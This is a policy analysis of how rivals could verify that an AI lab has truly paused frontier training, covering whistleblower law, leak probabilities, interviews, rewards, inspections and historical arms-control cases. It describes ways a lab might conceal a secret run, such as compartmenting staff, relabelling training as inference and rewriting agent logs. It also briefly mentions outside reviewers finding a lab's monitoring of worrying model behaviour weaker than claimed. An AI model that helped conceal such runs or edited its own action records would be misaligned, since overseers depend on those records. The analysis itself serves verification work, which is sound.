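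Even a protected report might never reach a rival. SB 53 does not list competitors or journalists among the permitted recipients. The attorney general may pass a report to other parts of government, but reports are exempt from public records law. The annual summaries that begin in 2027 will contain only anonymous totals. A rival would probably learn of a secret run only if the state took the lab to court or someone leaked the report.

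### Protection in Europe and in Congress

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects a wider group: employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants and shareholders. It has applied to violations of the AI Act since August 2026. In November 2025 the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the European Commission, opened an online tool that lets anyone report a suspected violation anonymously and answer follow-up questions. The directive sometimes also protects people who go public, for example when the authorities have failed to act. But authorities normally have three months to respond to a report, twice as long as Anthropic's minimum delay.

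The AI Act does not prohibit training, so here too the engineer needs a violation to report. If the lab meant to sell the model in Europe, a secret run might violate the duty to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP. However, a lab that notified the Commission confidentially while telling the public that it had paused would have complied with this duty. An engineer in San Francisco could use the reporting tool but would probably get little help from European employment law.

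Congress has not passed an equivalent law. Republican Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties sponsored the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which went to committee in May 2025. Legisletter's *S. 1792* shows no further action by June 2026. That month, Grassley and Democratic Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress is still negotiating. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, call the amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote.

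The Senate bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law or a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, with no minimum number of deaths. An employee who won a retaliation case could get the job back with double back pay. Gitau and colleagues support the bill but identify several gaps. The bill would protect reports of danger only if the company failed to "appropriately respond", a phrase that courts might take years to interpret. It would not cover reports of state-law violations, so an engineer who could point only to a violation of SB 53 would have no federal protection. It would also leave out researchers at independent evaluation groups and would not stop an employer from threatening a whistleblower's visa.

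Another federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, could weaken California's existing protections. As introduced in July 2026, it gave whistleblowers no way to report violations of its own rules, according to *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, by the advocacy group ARI. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a LessWrong post, reports that the bill's sponsors expected it to override parts of SB 53, which might include the rule against misleading statements. A revised version appeared in November, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

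### The chance that someone talks

If *n* people know about a secret run, each has a probability *p* of reporting it in a year, and they decide independently, the chance of at least one report in *t* years is

1 − (1 − p)^(n × t)

If 100 people each have a 2% chance of reporting in a given year, the chance of at least one report is 87% over a full year but only 21% over six weeks. The table also shows how far six weeks of silence would lower a rival's suspicion from 20%, assuming the rival would hear of any report and nobody makes false ones.

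| People who know | Chance of a report in a year | Chance in six weeks | Suspicion after six silent weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 2% | 19.6% |
| 30 | 45% | 7% | 19% |
| 100 | 87% | 21% | 17% |
| 500 | Over 99.9% | 69% | 7% |

Both the 2% figure and the independence of people's decisions are assumptions. If the 100 people work in ten teams and everyone follows their team leader, there are only ten independent decisions, and the chance of a report within six weeks falls to 2%.

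A company's culture can link employees' decisions more broadly. Suppose there is a 50% chance that each employee has a 4% yearly probability of reporting, and a 50% chance that nobody would ever report. The average is still 2%, but the chance of exposure in a year falls from 87% to 49%, and adding employees cannot raise it above 50%. Over six weeks, the chance falls only from 21% to 19%. Linked decisions therefore matter most in a long pause, when a rival would otherwise find silence most reassuring.

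### What real cases suggest

Tips are the most common way companies discover fraud. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners found in its 2024 global survey that tips exposed 43% of cases, and that more than half of those tips came from employees. But the survey includes only detected frauds, and the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales estimate that only about a third of frauds at large US companies are detected.

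Discovery also takes time, typically 12 months for the frauds in the 2024 survey. If the chance of exposure stayed constant and half of frauds were exposed within a year, only about 8% would be exposed in the first six weeks.

AI lab employees often speak publicly about their work. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter demanding a right to warn the public about AI risks. According to Sayidali and colleagues, one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that safety researchers resigned from OpenAI and Anthropic with public warnings in February 2026. Hashim and colleagues note that in November the *New York Times* described a debate inside Anthropic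 over whether to stop training better frontier models.

These cases show that many employees are willing to embarrass their employers and that internal arguments can reach the press. But most of the cases concerned general dangers or company policy, and several people spoke only after leaving. A secret training run is a specific fact that few people might know, and disclosing it could break a confidentiality agreement. Whistleblowers told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get approval before disclosing information to federal authorities, according to the CITP Blog's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements.

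Anthropic's pause last summer seems to have stayed private until the company announced it, which also suggests that labs can keep their training schedules secret. Many employees must have known, but they had little reason to leak an honest pause, so the episode is only weak evidence of whether they would leak a dishonest one.

The Soviet biological weapons programme is a far more extreme case. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972, then expanded its secret work on them. Much of it took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that officially developed medicines and vaccines and employed roughly 30,000 people. Estimates of the whole programme's workforce are about twice as high. Western governments were suspicious, especially after anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.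 The West learned the programme's true scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989.

If each of 30,000 employees had a 2% chance of coming forward each year, about 9,000 would have done so in 15 years. There was one important defector in that time, which implies a yearly rate closer to one in 450,000 per employee. Even if only 1,000 employees understood that they were making illegal weapons, the rate was about one in 15,000.

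Employees of an American lab would surely be more willing to talk than Soviet scientists, who risked prison or execution and could rarely travel abroad. An AI researcher can resign and quickly find another job. But the lab could copy the Soviet practice of telling most people only what their own task required. An engineer who sees 30,000 busy chips might then accept that they are doing permitted post-training.

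### How a rival could use a report

An anonymous accusation is easy to make, and a competitor, a resentful former employee or an investor betting against the lab's shares might have a reason to invent one. Suppose 100 people would know about a secret run, which gives a 21% chance of a genuine report within six weeks. If there is also a 5% chance of a false accusation, whether or not the lab is cheating, a single anonymous report should raise a rival's suspicion from 20% to about 55%. If the chance of a false accusation is 50%, suspicion should rise only to 23%.

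Checkable details are therefore much more useful than the accusation itself. A report that gives a building, a start date and the number of chips used leaves the verifier with a small set of power readings, chip records and cloud bills to examine, or a place to send inspectors. A second witness also helps if the two could not have agreed on a story beforehand. In the Soviet case, Biopreparat's former deputy head, Kanatjan Alibekov, moved to the United States in 1992 and confirmed much of what Pasechnik had said.

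Rivals also learn about one another informally, because researchers often move between labs. California does not enforce noncompete agreements, so someone who worked at Anthropic in November could be at OpenAI in January. Confidentiality agreements and trade secret law still apply, and a lab that questioned new employees about their former employer could face a lawsuit. This information is likely to arrive as rumour, and often after a short pause has ended.

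### Interviews and rewards

A verifier could question employees, as Baker and colleagues suggest, instead of waiting for someone to come forward. A neutral interviewer could choose employees at random and ask each one privately whether they knew of any training run above the agreed size since the pause began. Regular interviews would protect a whistleblower, since attending one would not attract suspicion. A narrow question would also reveal few of the lab's secrets.

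Suppose a lab has 2,000 technical employees, 100 of them know about a secret run, and an interviewer questions 50 at random. There is a 92% chance that at least one of the 50 knows. If each person who knows has a 20% chance of admitting it or giving an inconsistent answer, the interviews have about a 40% chance of exposing the run. If only ten employees know, the chance of exposing it falls to 5%.

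The interviewer would do much better by choosing people who would almost certainly know, such as those who assign work to the largest clusters. On the same assumptions, ten interviews with people who all knew would have an 89% chance of success. However, the lab could coach its staff, in which case their answers would not be independent. The method also depends on the lab providing an honest list of who does what. California's proposals of November 2026 include independent monitors for AI labs, which could give someone outside the company the access needed for such interviews.

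Rewards could make employees more willing to volunteer information. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. SB 53 offers no reward, and even 30% of its maximum penalty for one violation would be $300,000, much less than the shares Kokotajlo stood to lose. Gitau and colleagues propose fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue for companies that retaliate. If lawmakers set the same penalty for lying about a pause, a lab with $5 billion in revenue could be fined $50 million, and a whistleblower paid at the SEC's rates would receive $5–15 million.

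Dyck, Morse and Zingales found some evidence that financial rewards encourage employees to expose fraud. Among the large corporate frauds they studied, employees exposed 41% of those in health care, where US law often gives whistleblowers a share of what the government recovers, and 14% of those in other industries.

A lab could also offer its own reward by depositing $20 million with a neutral party, payable to anyone who proved that the lab had trained during the pause. It would release its employees from confidentiality on that question alone. An honest lab would expect to get the money back. If the offer raised each person's yearly chance of reporting from 2% to 20%, the chance of exposure within six weeks, for a run known to 100 people, would rise from 21% to 92%. A rival that had put the probability of a secret run at 20% could then lower it to about 2% if nobody came forward in that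 time. The reward would also attract false claims, so someone independent would have to judge the evidence.

### When AI agents do the work

All these methods become weaker if fewer people need to know about a training run. A large run has needed engineers to prepare the data, write the code, watch for faults and restart failed machines. As AI agents take over more of these tasks, a lab might need ten people instead of 100, which would cut the chance of a report in six weeks from 21% to about 2%. They would probably be senior staff with valuable shares and close ties to the leadership, so each might also be less likely to talk.

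Hashim and colleagues describe growing concern that AI may soon be able to train a more powerful successor by itself. Even then, a lab would have to explain the use of tens of thousands of chips to its finance staff and cloud suppliers, although they might not know what the chips were used for. The AI agents doing the work would also leave records of their instructions and actions. A verifier could examine those records if the lab had committed to them as they were made, but otherwise the lab could delete or rewrite them. An agent might also report a violation, but rivals could not rely on this because the lab controls the agent's training and access to the outside world.

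## Inspections: South Africa, Iraq and outside evaluators in AI labs

An inspector does not have to wait for an employee to come forward, and can check what staff say against records. South Africa convinced international inspectors in the 1990s that its banned weapons no longer existed. Iraq tried to do the same in 2003 and failed, although its stockpiles were also gone. Much of the difference was in the records each country had made at the time.

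### South Africa's uranium

South Africa built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them, and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. In September it agreed to inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. South Africa's first declaration did not mention the weapons programme, according to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2014), by the former IAEA official Olli Heinonen. The inspectors had to check that the declaration was correct, meaning that everything in it was true, and complete, meaning that it left nothing out. *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of discussions from the US national laboratory PNNL, applies this distinction to the South African case.

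*在南非的核查*, by the IAEA officials von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos (1995), describes the first inspections, which began in November 1991 and lasted several months. Inspectors compared the stored material with operating and accounting records that staff had written while the plants were running. They needed South Africa's help to enter closed plants and find old records.

An enrichment plant turns natural uranium into a product rich in uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs, and waste that contains less of it. Since the process does not destroy any uranium-235, inspectors can calculate how much product a plant could have made:

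product = feed × (feed share − waste share) / (product share − waste share)

Each "share" is the proportion of uranium-235. Natural uranium contains 0.711%. If the waste contains 0.45% and the product 90%, a tonne of natural uranium yields about 2.9 kilograms of product. Six bombs with about 55 kilograms each would need 113 tonnes. If the waste really contained 0.46%, those 113 tonnes would yield 13 kilograms less, about a quarter of what one bomb needs. The waste figures are illustrative, but they show how a small measurement error can leave a worrying amount of material in doubt.

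In September 1992 the IAEA reported "apparent discrepancies" in the uranium-235 balances at two South African plants, but no sign of a weapons programme. President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the programme on 24 March 1993. The IAEA then added weapons experts to its team. The government promised open access, and the team interviewed people who had worked on the bombs and visited abandoned sites. By September 1993 the IAEA had concluded that South Africa's declared stock of highly enriched uranium was consistent with what the pilot plant could have produced, once the material used in the weapons was included.

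According to *South Africa* (2023), an archived note on the inspections, the government said it had already destroyed all the weapons components, drawings and software. It had therefore disposed of the information that would help someone build a bomb, but kept the records of how much uranium it had made. A lab could similarly withhold its training methods while showing an inspector how it had used its chips.

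The work was slow even with this cooperation. The IAEA's safeguards statement for 2010 was the first to list South Africa among the countries where the agency had found no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities. Anthropic's delay may be over in six weeks.

### Iraq's missing records

In the summer of 1991, Iraq secretly destroyed many of its banned weapons without inspectors present. It later admitted this but had too few records to show how much it had destroyed.

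Inspectors from the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) returned to Iraq in November 2002. By the time they left in March 2003, they had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of which no inspector had visited before. A separate IAEA team looked for nuclear work. The inspectors found some prohibited missiles and a few empty chemical warheads, but no stockpiles and no evidence that Iraq had restarted its programmes.

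Iraq still could not account for all its weapons. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, told the Security Council in January 2003 that Iraq claimed to have made 8,500 litres of anthrax and destroyed it all in 1991, but had no convincing proof that it had done so. An Iraqi air force document also suggested that Iraq had used 6,500 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared. Those bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Blix warned that the unaccounted-for weapons might not exist, but the United States and Britain treated the gaps as evidence of concealment and invaded in March.

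The Iraq Survey Group, a US-led team of more than 1,000 people, then searched the occupied country. It found only a small number of old chemical munitions and concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and had not resumed production. The group also learned that staff had dumped some of the anthrax near one of Saddam Hussein's palaces and had been too frightened to admit it. This is a reason to be careful with interviews, since people can give false answers even when the truth would help clear their government.

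An inventory signed by witnesses in 1991 might have settled much of the dispute over Iraq's weapons, but probably not all of it. Iraq had lied to inspectors for years, including about its biological weapons, so its opponents would have had reason to suspect forgery. South Africa's leaders, by contrast, had disclosed their programme voluntarily.

A lab that wants rivals to believe it has paused should preserve its records from the first day. OpenAI's two-week pause last summer is over, so a check today would depend on whatever logs the company kept. A lab could deposit a digital fingerprint of each day's logs with an outside body. This would cost very little and would later show whether anyone had changed the logs, but not whether they were true when the lab made them.

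### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR, the nonprofit that Anthropic has suggested as a verifier, published a review on 20 October 2026 of Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as "relatively lightweight". They based it entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic had the right to block the review or remove parts of it, but did neither.

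The internal report contained material that Anthropic left out of the public version. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reports that this included examples of worrying model behaviour and the monitoring system's response to it. After reading these, the reviewers thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They recommended that Anthropic publish four of the withheld items.

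Similar access would not reveal a secret training run, because a lab hiding one would leave it out of the report. The reviewers could judge whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from its evidence, but they could not search the company's computers for models the report did not mention.

Another METR team had much better access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an 11-week project, from 12 August to 29 October, that used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. The team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. The data covered both pre-training and reinforcement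 learning, according to a METR passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

If those figures were complete, a frontier run would probably have shown up in them. But the team depended on Anthropic for the figures. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Midway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety. That check would have been useful practice for auditing a pause, because someone would have had to sort the company's computing by purpose.

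The METR team was probably at Anthropic during part of the training pause that the company disclosed around 1 September. Its job was to study the speed of research, not to confirm the pause, but a similar team could confirm a future one.

### Evaluators with employee-like access

In September Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies with much the same access as employees. Mowshowitz lists embedded evaluators among the five principles for AI legislation in Amodei's November essay. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun working under these terms.

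According to 春夏冬, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment team. Anthropic withholds a few categories of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can require it to remove information in agreed categories and has the final say on what belongs in them. METR can still tell the public how much access it had.

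The lack of architectural details should not matter for checking a pause, because an inspector needs to know only that a run exists and how large it is. It is less certain that six evaluators would hear about a run that the lab hid from most of its own staff. Suppose a rival starts with a 20% suspicion of secret training. If the evaluators would have an 80% chance of finding and reporting a run, a clean report would lower that suspicion to about 5%. If secrecy within the lab cut their chance to 30%, a clean report would lower it only to about 15%. Nobody has measured these chances, but a lab could do so by asking a few employees to set up a harmless mock project and seeing whether the evaluators noticed it.

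Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, points out in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that access to people is not enough without expertise and methods that others can repeat. A rival would be more likely to accept a result if another team could repeat the check and get the same answer.

### The evidence an inspector would examine

The most direct record of a training run is in the logs of the job scheduler, the software that assigns work to chips. The logs list who started each job, how many chips it used and how long it ran. An inspector could also look for checkpoints, the copies of a model that a lab saves during training so it can recover from a failure.

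| Evidence | What it can show | How costly is it to falsify? |
|---|---|---|
| Job scheduler logs | What each chip was doing | Cheap if only the lab holds them |
| Stored checkpoints | Which models exist | Cheap to delete or move |
| Chip inventory | How much computing the lab could do | Expensive if inspectors check random chips |
| Cloud bills | Total computing the lab rented | Expensive, because suppliers have matching records |
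| Internal budgets | How the lab divided its computing | Cheap to relabel |
| Staff interviews | What large jobs were for | Harder as more people know the truth |

An unexplained checkpoint from a large model would be almost conclusive evidence of a violation, but finding none would be only weak evidence of compliance. Even the 480-terabyte training state in Lucid Computing's example would fit on a few large solid-state drives, which someone could carry out of the building.

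The inspector should therefore start with records that somebody outside the lab also holds, then see whether the internal ones agree with them. This can work much like South Africa's uranium balance:

unexplained chip-hours = chips × hours − chip-hours in declared jobs − recorded idle time

If declared jobs and idle time accounted for all but 5% of the chip-hours of OpenAI's 2025 fleet, the unexplained chip-hours over three months would be a little over half of what the example run needs. But this calculation cannot detect a training run that the lab has recorded as inference. To detect one, the inspector needs to replay some jobs or use technical monitors such as the network taps described earlier.

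Unannounced visits could help check things that change quickly, such as which jobs the chips are running. If an inspector can ask to see any group of chips at an hour's notice, the lab has little time to replace a training job with a permitted one. The inspector would still need to recognise the job, and could see only what was happening at that moment, so a visit would be most useful after a specific tip.

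### Levels of audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) that indicate how much trust an audit's conclusion deserves. AAL-1, the best current practice, is a time-limited audit of a particular system and relies heavily on information from the company. At AAL-2, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a near-term goal for leading labs, auditors see more private information, depend less on the company's statements and examine risks across the whole organisation. AAL-4 would provide continuous checks that could rule out significant deception by the company.

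A rival that suspects secret training worries about that kind of deception, but Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 unfeasible for now, for technical and organisational reasons. An AAL-2 audit could find careless omissions and inconsistencies in a lab's account of its pause, but it could not rule out a well-organised attempt to mislead the auditors.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit conclusions to lapse when their assumptions no longer hold, because a result can become misleading within days or weeks. A certificate that a lab was not training on 1 December would not cover 2 December, so verifying a six-week pause requires continuous checks or frequent visits.

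### The EU's powers over large models

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, including the duty to notify it of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The example run would pass that threshold within its first day. Labs reserve chips well in advance, so they would normally know before the run began that it would pass the threshold, and the two-week deadline for notification would start then.

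This duty could give the Commission a register of large runs, but only for models the Act covers. The Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so a lab could argue that it need not report a model it did not plan to sell in Europe. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of the largest models, but does not require it to tell competitors about a notification as soon as it arrives.

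The Commission can also request documents and evaluate a model, with access to its source code if necessary, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. These powers work best when the Commission already knows the model exists. The Act's evaluation rules do not give experts a general right to search a data centre for an undisclosed model.

A written question may be more useful for checking a pause. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer to a formal information request. For a lab with $5 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $150 million, compared with SB 53's limit of $1 million per violation. The Commission would have to connect the question to the company's duties under the Act, and a rival would learn the answer only if the Commission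 or the lab made it public.

### Why computing is harder to inspect than uranium

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 IAEA tools with possible equivalents for AI. The IAEA combines a country's declarations, the results of its own inspections and information from other sources, then looks for contradictions among them. An AI inspector could use the same method. Krawec rates a public database of news, research and company announcements as highly feasible, and voluntary reporting by developers as moderately feasible.

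Krawec rates an itemised inventory of the hardware in each data centre low, because no central body can compel companies to provide one. That is less of an obstacle for a lab that wants to prove that it has paused, since it can volunteer the inventory to an auditor if its cloud suppliers agree.

Many IAEA tools depend on measuring nuclear material, and AI inspections have no good substitute for them. IAEA inspectors can wipe a surface with a cloth and find tiny particles of enriched uranium years after enrichment work ended. In 2003 they found such particles at the Kalaye Electric Company in Tehran, even though Iran had renovated the building. Iran later admitted that it had tested centrifuges there.

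Computing leaves no comparable residue. A chip that trained a model for three months looks like one that answered users' questions for the same period, and overwriting its memory removes the remaining evidence. The IAEA could test South Africa's declaration even though the pilot enrichment plant had closed in 1990, before inspectors arrived. An inspector who reached a data centre that long after a training run would have to rely on records and witnesses, unless the lab had kept the model.

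Models are also easier to hide than bomb material because they can be copied. A country that hands over a kilogram of enriched uranium no longer has it, but a lab that deletes a model in front of an inspector may have another copy. A secret training run that finishes before the inspection could therefore give the lab a lasting advantage.

### Secrets and the choice of inspector

The information most likely to convince a rival may also help it compete. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative in its study of AI research, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much evidence as possible so that outsiders can judge the evaluators too. Cotra also writes that companies find it very difficult to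 share details privately with competitors, for social and legal reasons.

Checking that a lab has paused training should require less disclosure than assessing a model's safety. An inspector could publish the dates and sites covered, the largest unexplained block of computing and any refusal of access, while keeping details of the computing jobs confidential. Rivals could then see how much the inspector could not check.

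The lab also has to trust the inspector with its secrets. METR (2026) reported two security incidents from earlier that year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public AI models, and in May, others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. Anthropic's terms require the six embedded evaluators to keep their work separate from the rest of METR.

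Money and careers can affect an inspector's independence. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its 11-week study, but had free use of the company's models. One team member discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies. Anthropic is paying Accenture, another evaluator, directly, because no suitable independent fund exists. Brundage and colleagues recommend compulsory disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people moving between labs and auditors.

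An inspection can lose much of its value if a rival doubts the evaluators' independence. If the evaluators have an 80% chance of finding a secret run, but the rival thinks there is a 30% chance they would keep quiet about it, the chance that a run would be both found and reported is 56%. A clean report then lowers the rival's suspicion from 20% to 10%, instead of to 5%.

Letting the rival appoint the inspector would solve that problem but create a risk of spying. The UN's earlier inspection body in Iraq, UNSCOM, borrowed many staff from national governments, and in 1999 news reports revealed that US intelligence had used its work to spy on Iraq. The UN replaced it with UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN employees. A lab would have similar grounds to refuse an inspector who answered to a competitor.

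The two sides could instead agree on a list of qualified inspectors, each remove the names it distrusts, and choose at random from the rest. The rival could also submit questions in advance. A lab that has voluntarily announced a pause does not have to accept these terms, but if it chooses its own inspector, it should expect its rivals to discount the result.

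## The Soviet nuclear test moratorium of 1985 to 1987

A lab could invite checks before any rival has promised anything in return. The Soviet Union tried this kind of unilateral transparency with nuclear testing. It stopped testing in August 1985 and let American scientists install instruments near its main test site the following summer. The United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987.

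### A halt that rivals doubted

Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, began the moratorium on 6 August 1985, the 40th anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. It was due to end that December, but Gorbachev extended it four times and offered to make it permanent if the United States joined.

In *Citizen Scientist*, von Hippel and Kurokawa (2019) describe two objections from the Reagan administration. Officials suggested that the Soviets had just finished a series of tests and had no immediate need for more, and that the Soviets might be cheating with small explosions at Semipalatinsk, the main test site, in Kazakhstan.

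The first objection resembles the suspicion that Anthropic's delay was only an ordinary gap between training runs, and no instrument could have disproved it. The testing record gives it some support. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) counts 61 Soviet underground explosions and 62 American ones from 1984 through 1987, although the Soviet Union did not test for about 19 of those 48 months.

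Instruments could help with the second objection. Underground explosions send out seismic waves, but a small one can look like an earthquake or be hidden by the signal from a larger explosion. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards, in *A Study of Small Explosions and Earthquakes*, cite Russian sources for 343 underground nuclear explosions at Semipalatinsk between 1961 and 1989. The open technical literature appears to have described only 282 of them, so outsiders had published nothing on about 18%.

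### Three inspections or seven

The same uncertainty had helped defeat a complete test ban two decades earlier. On-site inspectors could have visited the sites of suspicious tremors, but they could also have spied. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven, according to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026). Daley argues that both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt to accept. The treaty signed that year banned tests everywhere except underground.

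If seismologists could not explain 50 tremors a year and one of them was a secret test, inspectors who chose tremors at random would have a 6% chance of finding the test with three visits and a 14% chance with seven. A year of clean inspections would lower a 20% suspicion of cheating to 19% with three visits or 18% with seven. Real inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors. But seismic stations inside the Soviet Union could have reduced the number of unexplained tremors, which would probably have helped more than four extra visits.

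### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, wanted a credible outsider to confirm that the Soviet Union had stopped testing. The Reagan administration would not let the US Geological Survey take part, and an international group of parliamentarians could not monitor the halt unless the United States also stopped testing. That left the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group. On 28 May 1986 it signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences that provided for three monitoring stations around the main test site in each country.

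The Americans reached Moscow in early July with 20 tons of equipment, but Soviet officials would not let them travel to the test area. In Columbia University's *Interview with Thomas B. Cochran* (2026), Cochran, who led the project for NRDC, recalls that both sides compromised by signing a memorandum agreeing that recording weapons tests was "not necessary" for the research. The team could then set up about 180 kilometres from the test site. Hardliners in the Politburo, the Soviet Union's highest decision-making body, strongly opposed the project. Velikhov remembers telling Gorbachev, who had suggested dropping it, that the Americans were already there.

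The first station began work on 9 July with portable instruments on the surface, while Soviet workers prepared boreholes 70–100 metres deep, where there is less background noise. Under the plan in *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987), Soviet staff would run the permanent stations, and American scientists would be based at the network's headquarters and make occasional visits. In February 1987 Americans were staffing one station and Soviets the other two, according to *Soviets to resume N-testing* (The Press, 1987).

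The permanent instruments could record high frequencies, which help to separate explosions from earthquakes. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) gives an example from a seismic array in Norway in 1979. The recording showed only a distant earthquake at 1.2–3.2 cycles per second, but at 3.2–5.2 cycles per second it also showed a half-kiloton nuclear test in Kazakhstan.

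NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) expected the borehole instruments to detect explosions of a few tons at the test site. Opponents of a test ban claimed that a huge underground cavern could weaken an explosion's signal 300-fold, a claim that von Hippel and colleagues consider exaggerated. Even with a 300-fold reduction, a one-kiloton test would have looked like an explosion of about 3.3 tons, close to what NRDC expected to detect.

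The first recordings showed earthquakes and no tests. But the stations began recording 11 months into the halt, and NRDC did not plan to install the borehole instruments until January 1987, shortly before the halt ended. If a single secret test had been equally likely at any time during the moratorium, even perfect monitoring from July 1986 would have had only about a 40% chance of catching it. For someone who initially saw a 20% chance of such a test, a clean record would have lowered that estimate to 13%.

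The Soviet Union's second test site, on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya, was within range of the arrays in Norway. On 1 August 1986 the arrays recorded a tremor in the area, which has few earthquakes. Smith reports in *Geosciences* that recordings from the region were not enough to identify it, but that more distant stations later showed it was an earthquake. A false alarm like this about a paused lab might take longer to clear up than the pause lasts.

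In February 1987 Soviet officials told the Americans to switch off their equipment for at least three days because testing was about to resume. The shutdown kept the Americans from measuring the tests, but it did not weaken their evidence about the halt, since they knew from the order that the halt was over. A lab could accept monitoring on similar terms, with instruments that run only while its training is paused. The lab would have to agree that rivals could treat any unexplained interruption as a sign that training had resumed.

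### What Washington did

The administration did not join the halt, and it hindered the American half of the project. It would let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed sites in Nevada only if they also watched a nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, the American method of measuring a bomb's power. The seismologists did not reach the Nevada stations until 1988.

Congress was more receptive. On 8 August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop funding all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year. Christopher Paine, who designed the measure, made it conditional on Soviet restraint to answer the charge of "unilateral disarmament", according to Columbia University's *Christopher Paine Oral History*. House and Senate negotiators dropped it shortly before Reagan met Gorbachev in Iceland that October.

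The two governments then turned to an older agreement, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. The United States had repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Van der Vink and Paine blame a poor adjustment in the formula for estimating an explosion's power:

seismic magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + bias correction

A and B are constants based on earlier tests. The rock beneath Nevada weakens seismic waves more than the rock beneath Kazakhstan, so equal explosions produce a larger signal in Kazakhstan. When American scientists applied the Nevada formula to an 80-kiloton test in Alaska, they estimated its yield at 300 kilotons. The official correction for Soviet tests was only about half of what the data suggested, which made legal tests look too large.

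In 1987 experts from U.S. and Soviet weapons laboratories met in Geneva and planned a Joint Verification Experiment, as the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* describes. Each country would measure a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The two explosions took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and at Semipalatinsk on 14 September.

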